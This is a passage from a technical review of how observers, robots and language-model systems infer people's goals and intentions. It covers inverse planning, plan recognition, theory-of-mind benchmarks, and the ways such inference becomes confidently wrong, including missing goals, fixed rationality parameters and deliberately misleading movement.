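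Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on dead ends in mazes with locked doors, where each key works only once and the goal is one of three coloured gems. In one maze, a person who wants the blue gem needs to collect two more keys first. She instead uses her only key on the first door, which leaves the blue gem unreachable. Someone with a complete plan for the blue gem would never do this. Someone who searches only briefly for a plan easily might, because the door brings her closer to the gem and her search can end before she notices that she will need another key. Few partial plans for the other gems involve that door, so SIPS treats opening it as evidence that she wants the blue gem.

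Eight people judged ten such paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS's inferences, against 0.51 for a method that solves an MDP for each goal and uses the softmax rule. The MDP method did badly when someone turned back for a second key. It kept favouring the earlier goal, because undoing a few steps is a fairly likely mistake under the softmax rule.

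The accuracy tests used four domains: Taxi, where a driver takes a passenger across a small grid; the gem mazes; a block puzzle with five words; and Intrusion Detection, where a hacker attacks up to ten servers and there are about 10³⁰ possible states. The MDP method had two versions. The ordinary version sampled states at random to estimate their values. The other received the test paths in advance and concentrated on the states along them, which would be impossible in real use. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the path was visible, and the average computing time per step.

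| Domain | Goals | SIPS | MDP method | MDP method given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gem mazes | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block puzzle | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In Taxi, which has only 125 states, solving the MDP is faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the larger domains the ordinary MDP method never gets useful values, and in two of them it does no better than guessing. SIPS also does well early on. After a quarter of the path in the gem mazes, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the version with advance knowledge. But 28 seconds per step is too slow for a robot in a kitchen, and in Intrusion Detection SIPS needed another six minutes before it could start.

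The simulated people in these tests either planned perfectly or followed the same model that SIPS assumes, which gives it an advantage. A further test used five real people, a very small sample, who each produced 30 paths. Again with three quarters of the path visible, SIPS identified the true goal 79% of the time in the gem mazes, where guessing would give 33%, and 73% of the time in the block puzzle, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy also depends on how the person estimates distance to the goal. When simulated block stackers used a cruder estimate than SIPS assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, partly because their behaviour was so erratic that any observer would have struggled.

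SIPS allows the person to revise her plan but assumes that her goal stays the same and comes from a finite list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead infers open-ended Python programs that describe subgoals, their order and physical constraints. It still assumes that the person has limited rationality, both in choosing steps and in carrying out movements.

### Learning the stops from several journeys

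Some detours are planned stops rather than mistakes or changes of plan. Baker and colleagues' subgoal model could infer that a person meant to stop somewhere on the way, but a regular errand may have several stops, and these may differ from day to day. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) presents a model that learns how many sets of stops there are and which stops each set contains.

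The setting is a warehouse with three destinations and nine items in three rows. Each job has one destination and one or more item lists, each naming at most one item per row. On each trip, the worker follows one of these lists. Workers may also pick up extra items, but only if this adds no steps. Passing an item is therefore weak evidence that it was on the list, while a detour to reach it is strong evidence.

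The model scores a list against a path by splitting the path at each stop, as Baker and colleagues' model does. If the path misses an item, the list gets a likelihood of zero. The model groups paths that share a list using a rule called the *Chinese restaurant process*. The prior probability that a path belongs to an existing list is proportional to the number of other paths on it, and the prior probability of a new list is proportional to a small constant, α. With seven other paths on one list and α at 0.015, the prior odds are about 470 to 1 against a new list, so the model adds one only when the evidence is strong. The computer starts with a separate list for every path, then repeatedly reassigns paths and redraws lists, and counts how often each list comes up.

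In the experiment, 29 adults saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and worked out how many item lists there were and what was on them. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97. The correlation was 0.64 for a version that analysed each path separately and 0.50 for copying the longest possible list from each path. In one job, every path detoured to item 5 and also happened to pass other items. People and the full model inferred that the list contained only item 5, whereas the simpler methods added extra lists to account for the other items. In another job, no path had a detour, but people still found the two correct lists because the same items came up too often for coincidence.

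Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that watches a worker, guesses which item from the last row is on the list, announces its choice and fetches it. The worker replans and skips that item. With only a few earlier paths to learn from, a helper using the full model did almost as well as one that knew the lists. Helpers using the simpler methods did worse, and their results varied more between runs, which would confuse a real person. The simulated workers always took the best route, though, and there were only 63 possible lists, few enough for the computer to check each one. The model also leaves out people's preference for convenient stops, since its prior doesn't depend on how efficient a list is.

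### Several plans at once

A woman who empties the dishwasher while the kettle boils is following two plans, and the observer has to work out which action belongs to which. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) does this by modelling how people carry out plans. Each hypothesis about her plans includes a *pending set* of actions whose earlier steps are complete. After she fills the kettle, the set contains switching it on and the next step in emptying the dishwasher. She can take any action in the set next, so switching between jobs needs no special explanation. If she leaves a job half done, its next step stays in the set until she returns to it.

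This takes a lot of computation when many actions fit more than one plan. If each of ten actions could belong to any of three plans, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to divide the actions among the plans. *SLIM* (2017) describes PHATT, a later recogniser from the same line of research, which builds and keeps every possible hypothesis as observations arrive. In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, Geib found that the number of explanations any complete method has to consider depends on the structure of the plan library. A designer can therefore reduce the computation by choosing the library carefully, while an algorithm that does less computation has to leave some explanations out.

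A planner can instead treat "coffee made and dishwasher empty" as a single goal and find an interleaved plan for it without an extra mechanism. Ramírez and Geffner see this as a major advantage over plan libraries, where it isn't clear how to combine two plans into one. But each combination has to be on the list of goals. Ten possible jobs give 1,023 combinations, so at two planner runs each, the observer would need 2,046 runs.

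To follow an interrupted plan, the observer has to remember how far the person had got. Krauthausen and Hanebeck, in *Intention Recognition for Partial-Order Plans Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, store the facts that later steps depend on, such as the numbers of dowels and boards already in place when someone is assembling a shelf. Storing more facts makes the number of states grow exponentially, so the method keeps independent parts of the plan in separate models. Two parts with 20 states each then need 40 states instead of 400. They tested the method on only one recording, three and a half minutes of simulated assembly in which the user stopped once to read the manual and once to clean a board. It recognised both interruptions and the return to assembly after each. A designer still has to write the rule for switching between models by hand, and Krauthausen and Hanebeck acknowledge that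 the number of states still grows exponentially within each part.

A single irrelevant action can make even recent methods fail. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested an existing recogniser that combines a planner with a hierarchical task network. It correctly inferred that someone was making spaghetti carbonara. When they added the irrelevant action of putting milk in a second pot, it inferred that the person was also making vanilla pudding. When the extra action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pot, it found no explanation.

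Zhang and colleagues' own method gives each goal a probability. It models a person who chooses a recipe for each task, does the steps in any order that the recipe and the kitchen allow, and may be at any point in the plan when the observer looks. A stray action lowers the probability of the true goal without ruling it out. They proved this property but couldn't test it, because they had no planner that could insert actions from outside the recipes.

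The rest of the method was tested on more than 1,000 possible meals. With 40% of the actions visible, its top answer was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the older recogniser. With 80% visible, the older recogniser was right 92% of the time and the new method 80%, probably because the test data came from a planner that always minimises cost, as the older recogniser assumes. The new method was also slower, taking 23.9 seconds per problem compared with 5.1. Its main benefit may be that it ranks the possible meals. With 60% of the actions visible, the true meal was among its top three answers 97% of the time, which is useful to a robot that can prepare for several possibilities.

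Computer use is at least as fragmented as kitchen work. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) learns tasks from recordings of screens and inputs, without a plan library. It treats the task behind each action as unknown and allows one task to cover several stretches of time, so writing a report still counts as one task if the person stops to answer a message.

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests software that has to untangle such activity and suggest what the user will want next. It contains 100 recordings of about 32 screenshots each, in which users switch between tasks and browse aimlessly. Some recordings contain no intent worth acting on, and for those the right answer is to suggest nothing. A system that averages one false suggestion per recording of this kind loses 41% of its overall score. The correct answers are the intents that at least two of three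 annotators inferred from the screenshots and a description of the user, so a high score again means agreement with other observers.

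## Can language and vision-language models infer intent without a hand-written model?

A planner can work out that a saucepan can replace a broken kettle only if someone has listed the goals and described what every pan and hob can do. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, contains a lot of this knowledge. Researchers have used these models in three ways. Some ask the model what a person wants. Others use it to supply the parts of an inverse planner that a designer would otherwise write. Others use a model that takes video as input to list possible intents and then pick one.

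### Asking for the answer directly

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in May 2026. "Zero-shot" means the models got no training or worked examples for the task. Each prompt contained a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions someone had taken. The model had to score every goal, with scores adding up to 1, and name the goal or goals with the top score. The problems came from four standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and averaged about 14 candidate goals.

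For comparison, they ran a conventional recogniser based on *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a goal must include. It ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks observed so far. The table shows how often the true goal was among the goals named.

| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
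| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

The scores in the top row overstate how well the language models did. With a tenth of the actions visible, the three OpenAI models listed between four and five goals on average, while the landmark method listed 1.3. In the easiest domain, which has only two candidate goals, GPT-4o's answer always included the correct one, but it usually listed both. If the credit for a correct answer is divided by the number of goals listed, the landmark method scores 39%, GPT-OSS 28%, GPT-4o 16% and GPT-5.4 15%.

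This also explains why GPT-5.4 got worse between the first two rows. It went from naming 4.6 goals to 2.0, and the true goal was often among those it dropped. GPT-4o had a more serious problem. As it saw more actions, it named fewer goals but was no more likely to include the right one. It also tended to favour the first goal in the list.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small model run on the researchers' own machine, did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A likely reason is that it reasoned more before answering. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200, only about 300 more than GPT-4o. The prompt put the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason before answering could not use its explanation to work out the scores. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately and leave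 open whether the reverse would help. The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing. Qwen sometimes detected a gap, declared the sequence impossible and gave no answer.

These figures come from four models with one prompt, and stronger models have come out since, so the figures don't establish a limit on the approach. The prompt also contained a hand-written description, so the models weren't working without one.

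### Language models inside an inverse planner

Inverse planning needs the probability of a person's actions under each goal, which usually requires solving an MDP or running a planner. BIP-ALM, the system introduced in *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), estimates this probability with a language model instead. It answers questions about someone looking for things in a simulated flat. It first turns a video and its accompanying text into a single symbolic record of the scene and the person's actions. Each question supplies two hypotheses about what the person wants and believes, and a language model fine-tuned on such records estimates which one better explains the actions.

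*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends this to two people with a method called LIMP. LIMP accounts for what a person believes, whether they mean to help or hinder the other, and what they think the other wants. The language model scores what people say as well as what they do. According to *MuMA-ToM*, LIMP works from ordinary language and, unlike BIP-ALM, needs no hand-designed symbols or fine-tuned model.

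In both systems, the designer still decides which hidden variables matter. AutoToM, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, tested with GPT-4o, automates that choice too. The language model reads the question and proposes a minimal set of variables, such as the person's goal and belief. It suggests a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that link them, for example how likely someone is to open the fridge if she wants milk and believes it is there. Ordinary probability calculations do the rest. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or looks further back in time. It scores each version of the model by

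U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and α is the penalty for each extra variable. With two possible answers, H is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95%. A variable that lowers H from 0.69 to 0.20 is worth adding if α is below 0.49.

In one example, a florist has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The first version of the model leaves it unclear whether she noticed the damage. Taking her action into account makes it more likely that she didn't, because she would be unlikely to use roses she knew were ruined.

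Across five sets of questions, AutoToM was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. With variables specified by hand, it was right 82.7% of the time, so automating that step lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But AutoToM's scoring rule rewards confidence, even when the answer is wrong. If the language model misses the right explanation and strongly favours a wrong one, uncertainty is low and AutoToM stops searching.

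A bigger language model can also help. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy rose as the model inside the planner grew to 70 and then 405 billion parameters, especially when smaller models trained for the task guided it.

### What each person could have seen

A woman may look for her mug where she left it, unaware that her flatmate moved it while she was out. An observer that ignores false beliefs can misread her intent. A system that has watched the whole video is prone to this mistake because it may have seen the flatmate move the mug.

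*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes PIP-ToM, which is meant to prevent this by keeping a separate store of evidence for each person. The store holds what that person has seen, done, said and heard, along with the source of each item. If the flatmate says that the mug is in the cupboard, the store records that he said so, without treating the claim as true.

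PIP-ToM then adjusts the likelihoods of an existing inverse planner. It multiplies the relevant score by more than 1 if the evidence supports a hypothesis, by less than 1 if the evidence counts against it, and leaves the score unchanged if the evidence is irrelevant. The adjusted score cannot exceed 1.

The test of PIP-ToM's separate stores used 50 stories, each in four versions: an object moves to one of two new places, and the person either sees the move or doesn't. All the methods used GPT-4o and could almost always tell where the object really was. When asked where the person believed it was, GPT-4o alone was right 57% of the time, AutoToM 57.5% and PIP-ToM 98.5%. Without the separate stores, PIP-ToM was right only 22% of the time when the person hadn't seen the move, and all its mistakes gave the object's real location.

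These stories were written lists of events that recorded who was present. A robot in a kitchen would have to work out from a camera whether the woman was looking, and Liao and colleagues have not tested how much mistakes at that stage would affect PIP-ToM's performance.

They also compared the systems on the original household questions. The MMToM-QA questions have two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

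| Method | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-4o | 64.3% | 48.0% | 35.3% |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 50.7% | 76.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
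| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

Without PIP-ToM, the newer model, GPT-5.4, answered nearly every question about beliefs correctly but did no better than chance on questions about goals. Poor perception is unlikely to explain the failure on goals, because the belief questions were about the same kind of episodes. Adding PIP-ToM raised the model's score on goals by 42 points, so the structure of an inverse planner still mattered a great deal, at least for this model and these questions.

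Scores from different papers are harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 76.7% for BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA, while its average in the table above is 56.2%.

PIP-ToM's advantage over AutoToM also comes partly from reintroducing hand-written knowledge. Task-specific rules specify which kinds of evidence can support each kind of claim, and new kinds of mental state may need new rules. When Liao and colleagues removed these rules and the adjustments that depend on them, accuracy on goals fell from 90.3% to 70.5%, about the same as AutoToM's.

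### Predicting what each goal would lead to

A robot can also use a language model to predict what the person would do next under each goal, then check which prediction came true. In August 2026, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues tried this in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* with GPT-5.4 nano, a small, fast model. In the task, a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each partner has a picture of the finished structure from one side and can't see the other's picture.

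The robot considers four pictures that the person might have. For each one, the language model predicts what the person would do, and a second step compares the predictions with the person's moves so far. The robot uses the degree of match as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so it doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every picture. An ordinary program checks that each move the robot proposes is physically possible.

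Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They took 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 with a version that did not infer their goal. With the third, which was trained by reinforcement learning, four of the five gave up in frustration. The average probability of the true picture started at 25% and rose at both updates in a typical task.

This is encouraging, but a difference of about one step among five people is weak evidence. The participants could also talk to the robot, so some of the increase in probability may have come from what they told it. The full system looks especially good next to the reinforcement-learning robot because that robot depended on a familiar partner. In simulation, two reinforcement-learning robots that had trained together succeeded every time, but one paired with a language-model planner never succeeded. Two language-model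 planners succeeded in six runs out of ten.

### Guessing what else the person could have done

An action is informative only when compared with what else the person could have done. Two people at a food truck who take bites from the same burrito are probably close, unless they had no way to cut it in half. In maze experiments, the experimenter lists every possible move, but nobody supplies such a list for everyday life.

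Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to fill the gap. In their study of September 2026, the model reads a short story and what the pair did, then proposes other things they might have done, usually two to four. Separate prompts score each option for how well it satisfies the pair's desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A fixed formula combines the scores:

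utility = w₁ × desire × satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the exponent γ come from fitting the model to people's answers. A softmax over the options turns utilities into probabilities, and Bayes' rule then gives the pair's desire, their intimacy or the effort involved, whichever is unknown.

Suppose eating the burrito is worth 3 units and walking away 0. Sharing bites subtracts 4 units for colleagues and 0.5 for a couple because of discomfort, while fetching a knife subtracts 1 for effort. Colleagues would then share bites with probability 0.04 and a couple with probability 0.59. If the two relationships were equally likely beforehand, seeing the pair share bites raises the probability that they are a couple to 93%. If the knife is far away and fetching it subtracts 4 units, the probability rises only to 81%. If the language model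 fails to propose the knife as an option, the result is 77%, even when the knife was right beside them. A missing option can therefore distort the inference, just as a missing goal can.

Across six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States, the full model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with people's average changes of opinion. Each prediction was for a story that had not been used to fit the weights. A version without social discomfort could not explain why the same action means different things between colleagues and between partners. Weights fitted to the food stories also worked well for stories about acts such as sharing a bed or a secret.

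As in the maze experiments, the score measures agreement with human observers. The language model was instructed to answer like an ordinary American adult. Countries differ in which ways of eating they consider intimate, and Chen and colleagues note that the method would need to be checked against local data elsewhere.

### Proposing intents from video

In all of these systems, a person supplies the possible goals, or at least the kinds of answer. IntentVLM (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, April 2026) is meant to work without this input. One video-language model generates five candidate intents from a clip. A second, given the same clip, selects the candidate that best explains it. Both are versions of Qwen3-VL, the first with 8 billion parameters and the second with 4 billion. The system treats goal and intent as the same thing, on the assumption that the person in the clip isn't deceiving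 anyone or attempting the impossible.

The training clips come from IntentQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, with five options per question. The first model learns to write all five options, four of which are wrong, so it learns to produce plausible quiz options as much as plausible intents. The second model learns to pick the right answer.

The second model answered 85% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78% for people and 58% for the best older system. But the five answer options came from the dataset, so the test doesn't measure the quality of the first model's proposals. The options also contain strong hints about which one is correct, since a GPT model that never saw the videos scored 52%, when guessing would score 20%.

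The advantage largely disappears without the supplied answers. The next table compares each system's written answers on the test clips with the correct ones. The first measure counts shared words, and the second compares meaning using numerical representations of the two answers.

| System | Shared words | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no extra training | 19.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained to answer directly | 13.2 | 35.9 |
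| IntentVLM, propose then choose | 19.2 | 34.7 |

Training a model to answer directly lowered its score on shared words. IntentVLM's approach of proposing and then choosing recovered that loss, but the untrained model still scored slightly higher on shared words and clearly higher on meaning. On a second set of clips, IntentVLM led on shared words by about one point but was again behind on meaning. These measures are crude. "Make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words, although a robot could act on either. It would be better to have people judge whether the answer was right, or to check whether the robot's help was useful.

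### Compared with a hand-written model

Language models have their clearest potential advantage when goals are open-ended, because they can suggest a goal that nobody has listed, such as "descale the kettle with vinegar". There is also the least evidence for this use, since almost every good result above comes from a test that supplied the goals. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) names this as a key limitation of BIP-ALM and LIMP, which researchers had tested only on multiple-choice questions.

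Open-ended lists also make it harder to get the probabilities right. In PIP-ToM, each likelihood is the language model's probability of giving one of two responses, as if to a yes-or-no question. These scores need not add up to 1 across the person's possible actions, which can favour vague goals. Suppose the woman picks up a mug, and the language model gives this a score of 0.9 if she is making coffee and 0.95 if she is "doing something in the kitchen". The vague goal then scores higher. In a proper policy, a goal that fits 20 actions equally well can give each a probability of only 0.05, so it would score far lower than making coffee. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the softmax to the proposed options, although the result then depends on having a good list.

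Liao and colleagues caution that PIP-ToM's final scores may not be calibrated, so answers scored at 80% may not be right 80% of the time. An MDP with a badly chosen β isn't calibrated either, but a designer can fit β to recordings of real people. A language model's scores, however, may shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the list.

The time and computation needed depend on how much the language model has to do. In the planning problems, the landmark method took two to five seconds, GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and cost about two cents, and GPT-OSS took about two minutes. With GPT-4o, AutoToM used about 8,000 tokens for each MMToM-QA question and PIP-ToM used about 7,000. On stories about nested beliefs, AutoToM used 323,000 tokens with a small open model. These delays and token counts may be acceptable for analysing a recording, but a kitchen robot has to update its estimate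 every time the woman does something. Mangalindan and colleagues chose a small model partly to limit the delay, and their robot updated its estimate only on every second turn.

Wrong answers are easier to diagnose in systems built around an inverse planner than in directly prompted models. A directly prompted model can generate an explanation for its answer, but the explanation may not match its scores. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation stated that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. By comparing PIP-ToM's answers with and without the separate stores, Liao and colleagues could sort 121 errors by cause, and found that 63% fitted a pattern of using information that the person didn't have. However, the language model's individual scores can't be traced any further. If an MDP gives an odd likelihood, a designer can trace it to a cost or to β and correct it, but a language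 model has no equivalent number to correct when it gives the wrong probability that someone will open the fridge.

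## Why can an observer be confident and wrong, and can it notice?

In nearly all tests so far, the observer's list of possible goals has included the person's true one. In a real kitchen, the designer will leave some goals off that list, and the observer's probabilities may not show that anything is missing.

### A goal missing from the list

In the kitchen grid, the woman is again at (0, 0), the kettle at (3, 0) and the back door at (0, 3), with β at 1. This time she wants a towel at (3, −3). She takes two steps east and then turns south. One observer lists all three goals with equal priors, and the other lists only the kettle and the door.

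| Steps so far | Kettle, all goals listed | Towel, all goals listed | Kettle, towel not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| East, east | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.989 |
| East, east, south | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.993 |
| East, east, south, south | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.993 |

The observer with the full list first favours the kettle, which is reasonable because someone who wanted the towel might have gone south straight away. It changes its answer at the first step south. The same step makes the other observer slightly more certain of the kettle. Someone who wants the kettle is unlikely to step south (probability 0.096), but someone who wants the door is even less likely to do so (0.060), because she has two good moves to choose from instead of one. The next step south is equally unlikely for both goals, so the posterior stays at 0.993.

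A posterior only ranks the listed goals. By now the whole path has a probability of about 0.0029 if she wants the kettle, compared with 0.038 if she wants the towel. Dividing by the total for the listed goals hides how badly the best of them fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that even methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

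*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, November 2026) measured how much this matters. WoRD uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn random noise into realistic examples. For each candidate goal, it generates paths that fit the movement so far, then weights the goal by how well they fit. In 200 simulated walks, Anschel and Keren removed the true goal from the list and left three wrong ones. The table shows each method's confidence at the end of the walk.

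| Method | Average probability of its top goal | Walks with a top goal at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| Distance and heading rule | 0.98 | 95% |
| Kalman filter for each goal | 1.00 | 100% |

The Kalman filters, which compare the walk with reference paths from a hand-written model of motion, were certain of a wrong goal every time. WoRD's confidence rarely passed 90%, but its average was 80%, almost the same as the particle filter's and still high for a goal that is certainly wrong. A robot that acts at 75% confidence would gain little from WoRD.

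Listing every conceivable goal can also reduce accuracy. When Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant goals to a list of two that included the true one, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. At least its average confidence also fell, from 0.91 to 0.60.

### Expecting too few mistakes

An observer can also be confidently wrong even when the true goal is on its list. Suppose the woman wants the door but first steps east, around a wet patch that the observer hasn't noticed. If the list contains only the kettle and the door, the observer then gives the kettle a probability of 0.88 with β = 1, and 0.998 with β = 3.

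Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved the general point. If a person's choice is worse than her best option by Δ, then

P(choice | true goal) ≤ exp(−βΔ)

so the likelihood of the truth falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also proved that if she never makes mistakes, her true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β. Their advice is therefore to guess low when β is uncertain. This has a limit, because at β = 0 the observer learns nothing. In simulations, a β fitted to the person's behaviour on known tasks did much better than a default of 1 when the person was erratic. A study with seven people pointed the same way for demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls.

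A fitted β is still only an approximation if people err in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming a softmax person with β = 10 harmed the inference far more than the biases did. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and takes a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further off. The observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one. Yet fixing β is still standard practice in learning from human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β with the reliability of each piece of feedback.

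Classifiers have no β, but their training can produce the same fault by rewarding them for putting all the probability on the labelled goal. Using recordings of real traffic, Anschel and Keren counted how often each method assigned a probability of at least 92% to a wrong goal. A trained classifier did so 48% of the time for vehicles at roundabouts and 51% for pedestrians at junctions, while WoRD did so 14% and 17% of the time. Vehicles in a roundabout follow the same arc until they leave it, so an observer should stay undecided for most of the way.

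### Priors from other people

Suppose the observer lists all three goals but takes its priors from another household, where people want the kettle 90% of the time, the door 9% and the towel 1%. After the first step south, the kettle's probability is 0.98 instead of 0.36. The towel doesn't become the most probable goal until the third step south, so the bad prior delays the right answer by two steps. Leaving the towel off the list is the same as giving it a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

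A model of how people move can also be learned from the wrong population. WoRD identified the right goal 85% of the time in the simplest simulation but 66% of the time for real pedestrians, at junctions it had not been trained on. Anschel and Keren attribute the drop to the change of setting. But real pedestrians may be harder to predict than simulated ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from training in the wrong places.

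### One decision counted twice

Multiplying the likelihoods of the steps treats each one as a separate choice. If the wet patch is two tiles wide, both of the woman's steps east follow from one decision to go round it. The first step multiplies the odds of the kettle over the door by 7.4, and the second multiplies them by 11.9, so they reach 88 to 1. If the second step was inevitable after the first, it carries no information about her goal, and the odds should have stayed at 7.4 to 1.

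Habits have the same effect over longer periods. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The softmax model knows where she is going and still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because under the Markov assumption the first four days make no difference. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to each whole policy π:

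P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Each observed action now changes the probabilities of the policies, so observing route A on four days makes a policy that includes route A much more likely.

They compared the two models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the softmax model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players. The goal was known in these tests, so they measured how well the models predict actions rather than how well they infer goals. But if a model can't explain people's actions even when it is given their goal, there is little reason to trust the goals it infers.

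### Movement meant to mislead

Most of these methods assume that the person ignores the observer. But someone hiding a birthday present might walk towards the kettle because the robot is watching. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes Masters and Sardina's definition, under which a step is deceptive if it leaves the real goal no more probable than some other goal. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal remains the most probable. On the walk to the towel, this point is (2, 0), four steps from the end, even for the observer with the full list, so the woman has misled that observer without trying to.

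A planner that tries to deceive the observer can mislead it much more. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), deceptive paths kept a simulated observer's prediction wrong for up to half of their length. In one case in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), the observer is nearly 100% confident in a decoy goal for several steps midway through the path, and shifts to the true goal only around step 30. Both papers use modelled observers, so they measure how exploitable the inference is, not how often people would exploit it.

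### Treating β as confidence in the model

The main reply to these problems is to let the observer doubt its own model. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues keep the softmax formula but stop fixing β. They treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, and infer it from each new action:

b′(β) ∝ P(action | state, goal, β) × b(β)

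b(β) is the probability of a given β before the action and b′(β) its probability afterwards. As in Yin and colleagues' later method, efficient steps favour high values. About ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, are enough to improve clearly on a fixed β and few enough to update in real time. If the goal is also unknown, the robot keeps a probability for every combination of goal and β.

In the kitchen, a person who chose each step at random would take two steps east and two south with probability 1/256, or 0.0039. Someone who wants the kettle, the goal the observer considers most likely, would take the same path with probability 0.0029 when β is 1, so random choice explains the path better. The next table shows what happens when the observer allows only two values of β, 0 and 1, the towel is not listed, and all four combinations of goal and β start out equally likely.

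| Steps so far | Kettle, β fixed at 1 | Kettle, β inferred | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | 0.989 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| East, east, south | 0.993 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| East, east, south, south | 0.993 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| East, east, south, south, south | 0.993 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The kettle's probability now falls towards one half as she walks away from it, and the forecast spreads out. After the second step south, the observer with a fixed β gives another step south a probability of 0.06. Inferring β raises this to 0.20.

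After a long record of normal walking, an observer could be slow to notice a sudden change. If the woman has taken 20 efficient steps towards a distant kettle, she would have to take 15 steps south before random choice became the better explanation of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities of the different β values move back towards equality between observations, which gives older evidence less weight. If the observer spreads a tenth of the probability evenly across the β values after each step, two steps south are enough.

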